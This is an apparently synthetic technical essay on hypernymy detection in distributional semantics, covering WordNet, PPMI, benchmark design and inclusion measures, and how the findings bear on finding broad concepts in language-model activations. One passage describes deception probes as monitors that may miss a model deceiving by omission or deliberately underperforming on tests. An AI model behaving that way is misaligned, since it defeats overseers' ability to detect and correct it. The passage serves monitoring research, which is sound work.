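# What hypernymy research in distributional semantics implies for finding general concepts in model activations

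## Is-a relations, word distributions and model activations

Hypernymy is the relation between a general term and a more specific one. A sparrow is a bird, so "bird" is a hypernym of "sparrow" and "sparrow" is a hyponym of "bird". Computational linguists have worked for more than two decades on detecting such pairs automatically, mostly with methods from distributional semantics, which studies the meaning of words through the contexts in which they occur. Researchers who study the inner workings of AI language models now face a related problem, because they look for general concepts, such as "animal" or "deception", in a model's activations, the numbers it computes while processing a text. The linguists recorded in detail where their methods succeeded and where a good score came from a shortcut, and much of that record may apply to the newer problem.

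### The is-a relation and its neighbours

The usual test for hypernymy is whether native speakers accept a sentence of the form "An x is a (kind of) y". If they do, x is a hyponym of y (Miller, Beckwith and colleagues, 1993, *Introduction to WordNet*). The relation is asymmetric. A sparrow is a kind of bird, but a bird is not a kind of sparrow. It is also transitive, so if a sparrow is a bird and a bird is an animal, then a sparrow is an animal, and whatever is true of every animal is true of every sparrow.

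A method for detecting hypernymy has to reject several other relations that tie words together just as closely. Co-hyponyms are two terms under the same hypernym, such as "sparrow" and "owl". Miller (1995), in *WordNet*, lists "pipe" and "tube" as synonyms, which share a meaning, and "wet" and "dry" as antonyms, which have opposite meanings. These three relations are symmetric, so swapping the two words changes nothing. The part-of relation differs from hypernymy because a brim is part of a hat but not a kind of hat. Formally, though, it is closer to hypernymy than the other three are, because it runs one way, and a hat is not part of a brim. It is also transitive, though Miller and colleagues add "with qualifications".

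Researchers usually decide which pairs count as true using WordNet, a database of English that psychologists and linguists at Princeton University began in 1985. By Miller's count, it held more than 118,000 word forms and more than 90,000 senses in 1995. Each basic entry is a synset, a set of synonyms that share one meaning. The synsets {board, plank} and {board, committee} separate two senses of "board". Lexicographers linked each noun synset to its hypernym, so a program can follow these links from "canary" through "finch", "passerine", "bird" and "vertebrate" to "animal". Such chains rarely have more than a dozen levels.

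WordNet simplifies in ways that matter to anyone who takes labels from it. Some synsets have more than one hypernym, so the hierarchy is not a tree. Nava and Wyart (2026) needed a tree for their analysis in *Hierarchical Concept Geometry in Language Models Emerges from Word Co-occurrence*, so they had to choose a single parent for each word. WordNet's links also don't record how typical a member is of its category, while people treat some members as better examples than others. In experiments that Miller and colleagues describe, people confirmed "A robin is a bird" faster than "An ostrich is a bird".

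### From contexts to vectors

The distributional hypothesis holds that words in similar contexts tend to have similar meanings. Linguists including Zellig Harris and J. R. Firth formulated it in the 1950s. Jurafsky and Martin (2025), in *Embeddings*, illustrate it with "ongchoi", a word most English speakers do not know. Someone who reads that ongchoi is delicious sauteed with garlic and superb over rice, and who has seen spinach and chard in similar sentences, will guess that ongchoi is a leafy green. The shared contexts directly support the conclusion that ongchoi resembles spinach, but the is-a judgement that it is a leafy green takes a further step.

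A computer can start from the same evidence by counting. It takes every occurrence of a word in a large body of text, looks at, say, the four words on either side, and tallies them. The following counts from Wikipedia are an example of Jurafsky and Martin's, with the table cut down to four words and five contexts:

| | pie | sugar | result | data | computer | total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
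| cherry | 442 | 25 | 9 | 8 | 2 | 486 |
| strawberry | 60 | 19 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 80 |
| digital | 5 | 4 | 85 | 1,683 | 1,670 | 3,447 |
| information | 5 | 13 | 378 | 3,982 | 3,325 | 7,703 |
| total | 512 | 61 | 473 | 5,673 | 4,997 | 11,716 |

Each row is already a simple vector for its word. Raw counts mostly reflect how common the words are, however, so researchers often replace them with a measure of association. Positive pointwise mutual information (PPMI) compares how often a word w and a context c occur together with how often they would do so by chance:

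PPMI(w, c) = max(0, log₂ [P(w, c) / (P(w) × P(c))])

The joint probability of "cherry" and "pie" is 442/11,716, or 0.0377. "Cherry" has a probability of 486/11,716 = 0.0415 and "pie" 512/11,716 = 0.0437, and the product of the two is about 0.0018. The words occur together about 21 times as often as they would by chance, and the base-2 logarithm of that ratio, their PPMI, is 4.38. "Information" and "data" occur together nine times as often as "cherry" and "pie" do, but their PPMI is only 0.09, because both words are so frequent in this table that most of their co-occurrences would be expected by chance. PPMI is zero for pairs that occur together less often than they would by chance, such as "cherry" and "computer".

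The textbook appendix *Pointwise Mutual Information (PMI)* notes that the measure is biased toward very rare words, which tend to get very high values. "Strawberry" and "sugar" occur together only 19 times in the table but still score 5.51, well above the value for "cherry" and "pie".

With PPMI in every cell, the distributional vector for "cherry" is (4.38, 3.30, 0, 0, 0) and the one for "strawberry" is (4.10, 5.51, 0, 0, 0). The standard way to compare two vectors is the cosine, which is their inner product (the sum of the products of matching entries) divided by the product of their lengths. The cosine is 0.96 for "cherry" and "strawberry", which are co-hyponyms under "fruit", and exactly zero for "cherry" and "digital", because no context has a PPMI above zero with both words. The cosine cannot show which word in an is-a pair is the broader one, since the cosine of x and y equals the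 cosine of y and x. *Hypernyms under Siege* (Shwartz, Santus and Schlechtweg, 2016) therefore compares such similarity measures with asymmetric ones, many of which test the distributional inclusion hypothesis, the claim that the characteristic contexts of a narrow term also occur with its broad term.

Real tables are far larger. Levy and Goldberg, in *Neural Word Embedding as Implicit Matrix Factorization*, worked in 2014 with a vocabulary of 189,533 words, which gives each word a row of 189,533 cells, most of them empty. Word2vec, a widely used program for learning word vectors, produces a few hundred numbers per word instead. In its skip-gram version it adjusts one vector for each word and one for each context until their inner product is high for pairs that occur in the text and low for pairs drawn at random. Levy and Goldberg proved that, if the vectors are long enough, the best solution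 makes each inner product equal to

PMI(w, c) − log k

where PMI is the logarithm in the formula above, before negative values become zero, and k is the number of random pairs per observed pair. Shorter vectors can only approximate this, and the training favours accuracy on frequent pairs. Word2vec thus compresses a table of the same kind as the toy one, shifted by a constant.

### What a language model computes

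A language model splits its input into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and starts with one vector for each. The vectors pass through a stack of layers, each of which updates every token's vector with information from the tokens before it. The vector for a given token at a given layer is called an activation. The model also has an unembedding vector for every token in its vocabulary. After the last layer, it scores each vocabulary token as a possible next token by taking the inner product of the activation and that token's unembedding vector. It then converts the scores into probabilities.

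Researchers can make the same comparison at earlier layers, using a technique called the logit lens. In an example from Northeastern University, the leading candidate for the end of "Miles Davis plays the ___" changes from "thing" to "jazz", then to "horn" and finally to "trumpet". "Thing" and "horn" are broader terms for the answer, while "jazz" is only associated with it. A researcher who reads concepts out of activations has to separate broader terms from associated ones, just as linguists had to separate hypernyms from words that merely occur in similar contexts.

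Word2vec, a distributional model, gives each word a single vector, so its vector for "mouse" blends the rodent with the computer device. A language model instead computes a new activation each time the word occurs, and the activation can depend on which meaning the sentence uses.

Even so, two studies from 2026 connect both kinds of vector to the same word statistics. Karkada, Korchinski and colleagues (2026) observed in *Symmetry in language statistics shapes the geometry of model representations* that how often two months occur together depends only on the time between them. They proved that word vectors learned from such statistics must arrange the months in a circle, and found the circle in word vectors trained on Wikipedia and in large language models. In word vectors with a moderate number of dimensions, the circle survived after they removed every sentence that mentions two months,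 because many other words also vary with the season. Nava and Wyart applied the same approach to hypernymy. They used the fact that words close together in WordNet occur together more often to predict a layout that first separates broad groups, such as plants and animals, and then finer ones, such as birds and fish. The prediction held for word2vec and for the unembedding vectors of Gemma 2B, a small model from Google. This is a reason to expect findings from distributional semantics to carry over, at least to unembedding vectors. The hierarchy result does not cover activations in the middle layers, which also depend on the surrounding sentence.

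### Directions, probes, autoencoders and steering

Most methods for finding concepts in activations assume that a model represents each concept as a direction, a vector v whose inner product with an activation h measures how strongly the concept is present. Garg, Kleinberg and Peng (2026), in *How Many Features Can a Language Model Store*, split this assumption, the linear representation hypothesis, into two claims. The first is that the model stores features linearly, so that an activation is a sum of feature vectors. The second is that a linear operation can recover each feature from that sum. The first claim can hold without the second, because a model may store more features than it has neurons, and their vectors then overlap. If only k of m features are present at a time, on the order of k log(m/k) neurons are enough to store all m, but that classical guarantee allows nonlinear decoding.

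A linear probe is the simplest way to find a direction for a concept chosen in advance. The researcher collects texts that involve the concept and texts that don't, records the model's activation h on each, and fits a vector w and a constant b so that w·h + b is positive for the first group and negative for the second. The vector w serves as the concept direction. High accuracy shows that the activations contain information that separates the two groups, but that information may be something that happened to accompany the concept in the chosen texts, and the model may not use it.

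Probes require labels, and nobody has labels for every concept. A sparse autoencoder (SAE) does without them. It builds on an idea that Zhong (2026), in *Linear representation hypothesis, feature superposition*, puts as follows: an activation is approximately a combination of a few base concepts. An SAE is a small network that learns a large dictionary of vectors d₁, d₂, d₃ and so on, and rewrites each activation as

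h ≈ a₁d₁ + a₂d₂ + a₃d₃ + …

with nearly all the coefficients at zero. Each dictionary vector, together with its coefficient, is a feature. Zhong (2026), in *Dictionary learning and SAE*, presents the method as an answer to the difficulty of finding concept vectors one by one. The researcher still has to work out what each feature stands for, usually by looking at the texts on which it is active. With broad concepts there is an added complication, feature absorption, in which a feature for the broad concept stays silent on some members because narrower features have taken over its part.

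To test a direction by steering, a researcher adds a multiple of it to an activation while the model is running, replacing h with h + αv, and observes how the output changes. In a hierarchy, steering from "bird" towards "fish" should change which kind of animal the model represents but leave the probability of "animal" unchanged, an expectation Nava and Wyart take from earlier work by Park and colleagues.

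### Membership and relation

"Finding a general concept" can mean two different tasks. In a membership task, the researcher has one input, such as the activation for a token in a sentence about a sparrow, and asks whether it falls under the broad concept "animal". In a relation task, the researcher has two concepts, such as "bird" and "animal", and asks whether one falls under the other. Linear probes usually perform membership tasks, but most hypernymy research is about relation tasks.

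Early versions of WordNet used the same link for "A heroine is a woman" and "Rosa Parks is a woman", although heroines are a class and Rosa Parks was an individual. The difference affects what one can infer. *WordNet Nouns* (Miller and Hristea, 2006) points out that women are numerous, but it is nonsense to call Rosa Parks numerous. Miller and Hristea went through 24,073 synsets by hand and marked 7,671 as individuals. The distinction was not always clear even to them. Hristea considered the Bible an individual text, while Miller considered it a class with members such as the Vulgate and the King James version.

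The two tasks are logically connected. "Bird" falls under "animal" if everything that is a bird is also an animal, so someone with a perfect detector for each could test the relation by checking that the animal detector is active whenever the bird detector is. Real detectors make mistakes, so a sparrow that activates only the bird detector may show only that the animal detector is flawed. A model might also correctly answer that sparrows are animals without having a single direction that is active whenever a text mentions a sparrow, an owl or a trout. In an evaluation, success at one task can also look like success at the other. Shwartz and colleagues discuss evidence that some classifiers trained on word pairs had learned only the characteristics of one word in the pair.

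Safety monitoring is mostly a membership task, and the concepts it needs are broad. Suppose a developer trains a probe to detect deception from a model's activations, using false answers to factual questions. The model may later deceive in ways the training examples did not include, such as leaving out a fact the user needs or deliberately doing badly on a test. A probe that has learned only the narrow concept "false factual answer" will do well on new examples of the same kind but miss the omission. The developer needs a direction for the hypernym, "deception", that also covers hyponyms missing from the training data. The direction must not be so broad, however, that it responds to any mention of lying, such as in a crime novel.

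## Choosing the members and the counterexamples

Testing a method for finding a broad concept requires both cases that fall under the concept and cases that do not, and the choice of each affects what a good score means. If the only counterexamples to (sparrow, bird) are pairs such as (sparrow, democracy), a method can succeed by detecting that sparrows and birds are related, without detecting that a sparrow is a kind of bird. Hypernymy researchers have built several public benchmarks with different kinds of counterexamples, and the same method can score very well on one and poorly on another.

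### How the benchmarks pick their pairs

Baroni and Lenci (2011), in *How we BLESSed distributional semantic evaluation*, started from 200 concrete nouns in 17 classes, such as birds, tools and vehicles. They paired each noun with words in known relations to it, such as "alligator" with its hypernym "animal", its co-hyponym "lizard" and its part "mouth". They also paired each noun with random words about as frequent as the related ones, and kept only those that every rater judged unrelated to it. The resulting benchmark, BLESS, has about 14,500 noun pairs. In 1,337 of them, the second noun is a hypernym of the first. About half of the remaining pairs are random, and the others are co-hyponyms or parts.

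Co-hyponyms make hard counterexamples because they appear in such similar contexts. *Learning to Distinguish Hypernyms and Co-Hyponyms* (Weeds, Clarke and colleagues, 2014) lists the 15 nouns whose contexts in Wikipedia are most similar to those of "cat". Two are hypernyms, "animal" and "creature", and the other 13 are co-hyponyms such as "dog" and "rabbit".

Another benchmark, LEDS, has 2,770 noun pairs, half of them true is-a pairs. According to *HyperLex* (Vulić, Gerz and colleagues, 2016), the true pairs come from WordNet, and the false ones were made by reversing true pairs and by matching their words at random. EVALution's false pairs are synonyms, antonyms, parts and attributes, so the two words are always related rather than matched at random. Weeds and colleagues built a set of 2,564 pairs from WordNet, in which no word occurs twice in the same position. Half are true, a quarter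 are reversed is-a pairs and a quarter are co-hyponyms.

### The share of true pairs and the difficulty of the false ones

In *Hearst Patterns Revisited*, Roller, Kiela and Nickel (2018) ran the same methods on several of these benchmarks. One of the methods, WeedsPrec, measures the extent to which the supposed hyponym's contexts also occur with the supposed hypernym. They scored each method by average precision (AP). For each true pair in a method's ranking, they calculated the share of true pairs among all pairs up to and including that one, then averaged these shares. A perfect ranking gets 1, and a random one gets roughly the share of true pairs in the benchmark.

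| Benchmark | Noun pairs or pairs | Share true | False pairs | AP of cosine | AP of WeedsPrec |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| BLESS | 14,542 | 9% | co-hyponyms, parts, random | 0.12 | 0.19 |
| EVALution | 7,378 | about 25% | synonyms, antonyms, parts, attributes | 0.29 | 0.39 |
| WBLESS | 1,668 | about 50% | as BLESS, plus reversed is-a pairs | 0.53 | 0.68 |
| LEDS | 2,770 | 50% | reversed and random | 0.71 | 0.87 |

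WeedsPrec gets 0.87 on LEDS and 0.19 on BLESS, although the formula is the same. Part of the gap is arithmetic. Precision, the share of true pairs among those a method accepts, follows the rule

precision / (1 − precision) = (true pairs / false pairs) × (hit rate / false-alarm rate)

where the hit rate is the share of true pairs that the method accepts and the false-alarm rate is the share of false pairs that it accepts. Adding more false pairs of the same kind changes neither rate, but it lowers precision. Suppose a method accepts 90% of true pairs and 5% of false ones. Its precision is 95% when half the pairs are true, as in LEDS, and 65% when there are about ten false pairs for every true one, as in BLESS. If only one case in a hundred were true, which is plausible for a monitor reading ordinary text, precision would be 15%.

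WBLESS, a roughly balanced selection from BLESS made by Weeds and colleagues, helps separate this effect from the difficulty of the false pairs. LEDS and WBLESS have about the same share of true pairs, but the false pairs in WBLESS are harder, and WeedsPrec scores 0.19 lower on it. BLESS differs from WBLESS mainly in its share of true pairs, and the score drops by another 0.49. By this estimate, the share of true pairs accounts for about 70% of the gap between LEDS and BLESS.

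But the two effects interact, so how much of the gap each one explains depends on which change is made first. If we instead started from LEDS and added false pairs of the same easy kind until the proportions matched those of BLESS, AP would fall from 0.87 to about 0.50, assuming the scores of true and false pairs form two bell curves of equal width. The share of true pairs would then explain a little over half of the gap, and harder counterexamples would explain the rest. Both figures are estimates, because the benchmarks also use different words and WBLESS has a different mix of false pairs from BLESS.

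The cosine results give more direct evidence that the counterexamples matter. Although cosine is symmetric, it scores 0.71 on LEDS, where many false pairs are unrelated words, but 0.53 on WBLESS, which is close to chance.

A single score also doesn't show which counterexamples cause the errors. Shwartz and colleagues compared true pairs with one kind of false pair at a time, and for each comparison they selected the measure with the highest AP on the first 100 pairs in its ranking. On BLESS, the measure selected for parts had an AP of 0.76 over the whole ranking, while the one selected for co-hyponyms had only 0.54. A measure selected this way can do well on the first 100 pairs but poorly on the rest. On the set that Weeds and colleagues took from WordNet, the selected measure had an AP of 0.91 on the first 100 pairs but 0.44 on the full ranking, slightly worse than chance.

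### When one word gives the answer away

Another weakness of BLESS is its true pairs. The portion that Shwartz and colleagues used for testing has 1,185 true pairs but only 129 hypernyms, so each hypernym occurs about nine times on average. Many are very general words, such as "animal" and "object", while the first word of each pair is always one of the 200 fairly specific nouns. A method can therefore do well on BLESS by checking whether the second word is general, without comparing it with the first. Measures of generality did best at separating hypernyms from co-hyponyms on BLESS, but they struggled on the WordNet set, where a true pair may be as specific as (quirk, strangeness).

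Weeds and colleagues tested the shortcut by training a classifier on the second word alone. On their selection from BLESS, it was right 75% of the time, compared with 74% for a classifier that used the difference between the two words' vectors. In an earlier run, the same words could occur in both training and testing. Classifiers in that run scored above 95% and did about as well when random numbers replaced the word vectors, so they could only have been learning which words tend to go with which label. This is known as lexical memorisation.

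Weeds and colleagues used this experience to draw up requirements for a fair test. It should have equal numbers of true and false pairs, and the words in the false pairs should be as similar to each other as those in the true pairs. Guessing which word is broader should not help, which is a risk because the more frequent word in a WordNet is-a pair is the broader one over 70% of the time. Finally, a classifier should not be able to succeed by remembering facts about particular words from training. Their WordNet set comes closer to meeting these requirements, but a classifier that saw only the second word still reached 69% on it, compared with 75% for one that used the difference between the two words' vectors. Classifiers seem able to recognise general words by their contexts, even when none of the words is repeated.

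Tests on activations can have the same flaw. If all the texts about animals describe the countryside and all the others describe offices, a probe for "outdoors" will pass as a probe for "animal".

### Better and worse members

Like WordNet, the benchmarks so far do not record typicality, which is how good an example of a category people consider something to be. People find a robin a more typical bird than a penguin, for instance. Typicality differs from graded membership, where it is unclear whether something belongs to the category at all. For example, Vulić and colleagues note that whether people count an amoeba as an animal depends on the context and on how much biology they know.

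HyperLex, a dataset by Vulić and colleagues, records both effects without separating them. At least ten native speakers rated each of its 2,616 noun and verb pairs on a slider from 0 to 6 for how far the first word is a type of the second. The published scores are averages, rescaled to 0–10. As types of animal, "cat" gets 10.0, "snake" 8.75 and "crab" 7.27. Raters agreed well, with an average rank correlation of 0.85 between two raters (1 would mean that they put the pairs in the same order).

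The averages for each relation show how people treat near misses:

| Relation of X to Y in WordNet | Average score |
|---|---|
| Y is four or more levels above X | 8.33 |
| Y is directly above X | 7.86 |
| Synonyms | 6.83 |
| Y is directly below X (reversed) | 4.75 |
| Co-hyponyms | 3.54 |
| X is a part of Y | 3.14 |
| Antonyms | 1.47 |
| Unrelated | 0.85 |

The raters scored 94% of true pairs higher than the same pairs reversed, but no cut-off on this scale would separate the relations cleanly. For nouns, distant hypernyms got higher scores than close ones, so a test made only of pairs like (sparrow, animal) would probably be easier than one that includes (sparrow, songbird).

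Distributional methods reproduced these judgements poorly. In tests by Vulić and colleagues, WeedsPrec had a rank correlation of only 0.16 with the human scores, while a simple comparison of word frequencies had 0.28. Using different vectors, Roller and colleagues later got 0.43 for WeedsPrec on the nouns, which is still far below the agreement between people.

Language models show a similar split between categories and typicality. In *From Tokens to Thoughts*, Shani, Soffer and colleagues (2025) tested more than 40 models on 1,049 items in 34 categories from classic psychology experiments. They grouped the items by their vectors and scored how well the groups matched the human categories, on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement. The average score at each model's best layer was about 0.55. To measure typicality, they took the cosine between the vectors for each item and its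 category name, such as "robin" and "bird", and compared it with human ratings. With vectors from the input layer, the rank correlation was below 0.15 for most models that generate text and 0.38 for BERT, an older model that reads text in both directions. The layers that separated categories best did worse on typicality than the input layer.

Sparse autoencoders (SAEs) do not seem to recover the missing structure. In *Beyond a Bag of Features*, Bolik, Stöpler and Andrzejak (2026) repeated the experiment, mainly on a small Gemma model, but measured similarity by how many active SAE features two words share. For most categories the correlation with human typicality was around zero, and the features were no better than ordinary activations at recovering category boundaries.

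But these results depend on how one asks the question. *How Humans and LLMs Organize Conceptual Knowledge* (2025) compared the probabilities that models assign to Italian sentences of the form "X is a type of Y" for two different members of a category. It reports that models picked the more typical member more accurately when the two differed greatly in typicality for humans. In *Revealing emergent human-like conceptual representations from language prediction* (2025), models first received two examples that marked the extremes of a feature within a category, and their representations of the other items then correlated strongly with human ratings (median about 0.80). That experiment measured particular features rather than typicality, but it suggests that models hold graded information that a cosine with the category name does not capture.

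Human typicality is therefore an uncertain guide to which members a model represents as marginal. A direction trained on robins and sparrows may well miss penguins, but it may also miss birds that no person would find odd. It is safer to include members that people find atypical and also to check which members lie far from the others in the model's activations.

### Words with several senses

A pair such as (bat, animal) is true for one sense of "bat" and false for another. When building their benchmarks, Baroni and Lenci avoided ambiguous nouns, while Weeds and colleagues kept only nouns whose main sense made up more than half of their occurrences in a sense-labelled collection of texts. Vulić and colleagues told raters to accept a pair if any sense of the words fitted, which is why (bat, animal) scores 9.52.

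The last rule is reasonable for judging words in isolation but risky for labeling activations, because it would mark a sentence about a baseball bat as a positive example of "animal". A probe would then be trained on wrong labels, and a correct probe would be scored as wrong for rejecting the sentence. Short neutral prompts, which Shani and colleagues and Bolik and colleagues both used, do not solve the problem, because "This is a bat" could refer to either kind of bat. Shani and colleagues found few ambiguous words in their data, so this probably did not affect their results. In general, though, researchers should label each occurrence of a word by its meaning in the sentence, rather than give the word one label everywhere.

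### Before collecting activations

A researcher looking for a "bird" direction should choose members from several branches of the category, including songbirds, birds of prey, waterfowl and flightless birds. The members should also appear in varied sentences, some without the word "bird". Otherwise the direction may represent the word itself or the most common kind of bird.

Each group of near misses should rule out a particular mistake. Bats and butterflies test whether the direction merely means "flying animal", and lizards and fish test whether it means "animal". Sentences about feathers, nests or birdcages that mention no bird test whether it responds to the topic of birds. It is best to report the false-alarm rate for each group separately. Ordinary, unrelated text is still necessary, because near misses alone cannot show how often the detector would raise a false alarm in normal use.

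The researcher also has to decide what to hold out for testing. HyperLex comes with a random split and a lexical split, in which no word occurs in both the training and the test data. The lexical split keeps only 1,487 of the 2,616 pairs, and it still leaves similar words on both sides. When Shwartz and colleagues split BLESS this way, "device" and "appliance" fell on opposite sides. Holding out a whole branch, such as all waterfowl, and at least one group of near misses is therefore a better way to test whether a direction covers birds in general. A random split is still useful because a deployed detector will mostly be applied to familiar kinds of cases, and the difference between the two scores shows how much performance depends on that familiarity.

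## Scoring inclusion and generality from contexts

WeedsPrec, whose scores differed so much between benchmarks, is one of several formulas that estimate whether one word is broader than another from contexts alone, without training on labelled pairs. Most test some version of the distributional inclusion hypothesis, under which "bird" is probably broader than "sparrow" if it occurs in the contexts typical of "sparrow" and also in others. Other formulas ignore this overlap and estimate each word's generality separately.

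### Two hypotheses and their first test

Geffet and Dagan (2005), in *The Distributional Inclusion Hypotheses and Lexical Entailment*, stated the idea as two hypotheses about word senses v and w:

1. If v entails w, all the characteristic contexts of v should also occur with w.
2. If all the characteristic contexts of v occur with w, v should entail w.

Entailment is a wider relation here than hypernymy. It holds if, in some contexts, a writer can replace w with v and a reader can still infer the meaning of w. "Company" can be replaced by its hyponym "automaker", but also by its synonym "firm" or its part "division". The hypotheses require a context to be typical of v but only to occur with w at least once.

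Geffet and Dagan tested the hypotheses on 400 ordered pairs of nouns, made by taking about 200 pairs that occur in similar contexts in both directions. Human judges had already decided which ordered pairs were entailing. For each noun, Geffet and Dagan extracted the 100 most characteristic contexts from 18 million words of Reuters news. A context was another word plus its grammatical relation to the noun. They then checked which of these contexts also occurred with the other noun in the pair. A context can be missing from such a small sample by accident, so they searched the web for up to 20 of the missing ones and parsed the results to confirm the grammatical relation. Inclusion held if no contexts were still missing after this search.

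| | Inclusion | No inclusion |
|---|---|---|
| Entailment | 97 | 16 |
| No entailment | 42 | 245 |

Inclusion held for 97 of the 113 entailing pairs (86%), which supports the first hypothesis. The second had weaker support, since only 97 of the 139 pairs with inclusion were entailing (about 70%). Inclusion was still informative, because only 28% of all ordered pairs were entailing.

Of the 16 exceptions to the first hypothesis, Geffet and Dagan traced 14 to words with several senses. "Capital" entails "town" when it means a seat of government, but one of its characteristic contexts was "capital flow", which belongs to the financial sense. After they separated the senses, the hypothesis held for 111 of 113 pairs, or over 98%. This test was more lenient than the one that gave 86%, because they made the correction by hand after seeing which pairs had failed.

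Separating senses hardly helped the second hypothesis, and 27% of the pairs with inclusion still lacked entailment. Some words have contexts that fit their whole subject area. "Eastern valley" and "industry of the valley" are typical of "valley", but "town" occurs in the same contexts, and almost any other word for a place would too. Other words are vague enough to occur nearly everywhere. "Element" occurred in every tested context of "violence". Inclusion is therefore closer to a necessary condition for entailment than a sufficient one.

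The result also depended on using grammatical relations as contexts. When Geffet and Dagan instead counted any word that occurred near the noun, almost every word included all the contexts of every other, whether or not it was entailed. A yes-or-no test of inclusion therefore gave no information about meaning. This happened because, in a text collection as large as the web, nearly any two words occur in the same sentence somewhere, often in unrelated clauses.

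### Measuring the degree of inclusion

Graded measures avoid part of this problem by giving more weight to stronger associations. Let x be the supposed hyponym and y the supposed hypernym, and let x[c] be the weight of context c for x, which can be a raw count or a PPMI value. WeedsPrec is the share of x's total weight that lies in contexts that x has in common with y:

WeedsPrec(x → y) = (sum of x[c] over shared contexts) / (sum of x[c] over all contexts of x)

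A single stray occurrence of y in a context is enough for WeedsPrec to count all of x's weight there. ClarkeDE is stricter and counts only as much of x's weight as y matches:

ClarkeDE(x → y) = (sum of min(x[c], y[c]) over shared contexts) / (sum of x[c] over all contexts of x)

Another measure, balAPinc, uses the order of the contexts. *Inclusive yet Selective* (Roller, Erk and Boleda, 2014) gives its main component in a form that ranks x's n contexts from the heaviest to the lightest:

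APinc(x → y) = [P(1) × rel(1) + P(2) × rel(2) + … + P(n) × rel(n)] / n

P(r) is the share of x's top r contexts that also occur with y. The relevance rel(r) is zero if the context at rank r does not occur with y. Otherwise it is 1 − k/(m + 1), where k is the context's rank for y and m is the number of y's contexts. The score is high when the contexts that matter most for x also matter for y. But an unrelated word can appear to include x's contexts merely because it is much more frequent, as Rimell (2014), in *Distributional Lexical Entailment by Topic Coherence*, points out. To guard against this, balAPinc also takes account of similarity:

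balAPinc(x → y) = √(APinc(x → y) × Lin(x, y))

Lin is a symmetric measure. It adds up both words' weights in the contexts they share and divides the sum by their total weight across all contexts.

Lenci and Benotto (2012), in *Identifying hypernyms in distributional semantic spaces*, added a second requirement. A hypernym should include the hyponym's contexts, but it should also have contexts that the hyponym lacks, because "animal" occurs where people write about animals other than lions. Their measure, invCL, combines the two:

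invCL(x → y) = √(ClarkeDE(x → y) × (1 − ClarkeDE(y → x)))

Suppose "sparrow" occurs four times with "fly", three times with "sing" and three times with "nest", while "bird" occurs six times with "fly", twice with "sing", four times with "nest" and three times with "swim". The smaller counts in the three shared contexts are 4, 2 and 3, which add up to 9. The counts total 10 for "sparrow" and 15 for "bird", so ClarkeDE is 9/10 = 0.9 from "sparrow" to "bird" and 9/15 = 0.6 from "bird" to "sparrow". To get invCL, we multiply ClarkeDE in one direction by one minus ClarkeDE in the other and take the square root, which gives √(0.9 × 0.4) = 0.60 in the correct direction, from "sparrow" to "bird", and √(0.6 × 0.1) = 0.24 in the wrong one.

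| Measure | sparrow → bird | bird → sparrow |
|---|---|---|
| Cosine | 0.89 | 0.89 |
| WeedsPrec | 1.00 | 0.80 |
| ClarkeDE | 0.90 | 0.60 |
| balAPinc | 0.69 | 0.55 |
| invCL | 0.60 | 0.24 |

Every measure except cosine gives the correct direction a higher score, and invCL does so by the widest margin. Its second requirement also lowers the scores of co-hyponyms. If "robin" occurs four times with "fly", four times with "sing" and twice with "nest", then ClarkeDE from "sparrow" to "robin" is 0.9, the same as from "sparrow" to "bird". But ClarkeDE from "robin" to "sparrow" is also 0.9, so invCL is √(0.9 × 0.1) = 0.30, half its value for the true hypernym, "bird".

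On real data the advantage was smaller. For each of the 200 nouns in BLESS, Lenci and Benotto ranked the words paired with it and calculated AP twice, once with the hypernyms as the correct answers and once with the co-hyponyms. Their contexts were grammatical relations and phrase patterns. Roller, Erk and Boleda later ran the same evaluation with simpler contexts, which gave the last two rows:

| Contexts | Measure | AP for hypernyms | AP for co-hyponyms |
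|---|---|---|---|
| Grammatical relations and patterns | Cosine | 0.23 | 0.79 |
| Grammatical relations and patterns | WeedsPrec | 0.40 | 0.45 |
| Grammatical relations and patterns | ClarkeDE | 0.39 | 0.45 |
| Grammatical relations and patterns | invCL | 0.40 | 0.38 |
| Two words on either side | invCL | 0.18 | 0.60 |
| Whole sentence | invCL | 0.13 | 0.59 |

Only invCL ranked hypernyms above co-hyponyms, and it did so narrowly. When Roller, Erk and Boleda repeated that test with the grammatical contexts, they got 0.36 for hypernyms and 0.38 for co-hyponyms, a difference that was not statistically significant. With the simpler contexts, invCL did no better on hypernyms than cosine, which scored 0.20 and 0.18. They concluded that inclusion holds only for some contexts, and that a method has to identify the relevant ones.

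### Generality without overlap

Other researchers started from the idea that broad terms occur in less informative contexts. "Chirp" tells a reader a good deal about its subject, while "eat" could have almost any animal as its subject. Entropy puts a number on this. A context that occurs equally often with two nouns has an entropy of 1 bit, and one that occurs equally often with 16 nouns has an entropy of 4 bits. Santus, Lenci and colleagues used this to define a measure called SLQS in *Chasing Hypernyms in Vector Spaces with Entropy* (2014). It takes the N contexts most strongly associated with each word and finds their median entropy, E:

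SLQS(x → y) = 1 − E(x)/E(y)

If the median is 2 bits for "sparrow" and 4 bits for "bird", SLQS is 1 − 2/4 = 0.5 in the correct direction and 1 − 4/2 = −1 in the wrong one. Shwartz and colleagues also tried the plain difference E(y) − E(x), which has the same size in both directions. In another variant, SLQS Row, they replaced the entropy of the contexts with the entropy of the word itself, so a word scores as general if its occurrences are spread evenly over many contexts.

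SLQS does not measure whether two words are related, so it could give "message" a high score as a hypernym of "alligator" if "message" has less informative contexts. Lo, Lam and colleagues (2023), in *Distributional Inclusion Hypothesis and Quantifications*, therefore also tested SLQS multiplied by cosine similarity. Neither version did much better than chance on their corpus of 36 million Wikipedia sentences. They attributed this to the corpus's small size.

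A word's range of contexts can also misrepresent its range of meaning. Herbelot and Ganesalingam (2013), in *Measuring semantic content in distributional vectors*, measured how far the words around a noun depart from the normal mix of words in the language. They expected a specific noun to distort the mix more than a general one. "Beverage" refers to far more things than "beer", but their measure classified it as the more specific word because people use it in a narrow set of contexts, with words such as "food", "wine", "coffee" and "tea". For "jewelry", the most strongly associated context was "mental", because of the album *Mental Jewelry*.

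### The frequency baseline

Much of the apparent success of these measures may come from word frequency. Suppose "robin" occurs ten times as often as before, 40 times with "fly", 40 times with "sing" and 20 times with "nest". Its meaning hasn't changed, but ClarkeDE from "sparrow" to "robin" rises to 1.0 and ClarkeDE in the other direction falls to 0.1, so invCL rises from 0.30 to 0.95. "Robin" is a co-hyponym of "sparrow", but it now scores much higher as a hypernym of "sparrow" than "bird", which scores 0.60. PPMI largely cancels this effect because it divides by the word's overall frequency, but a frequent word still has more chances to appear at least once in any given context.

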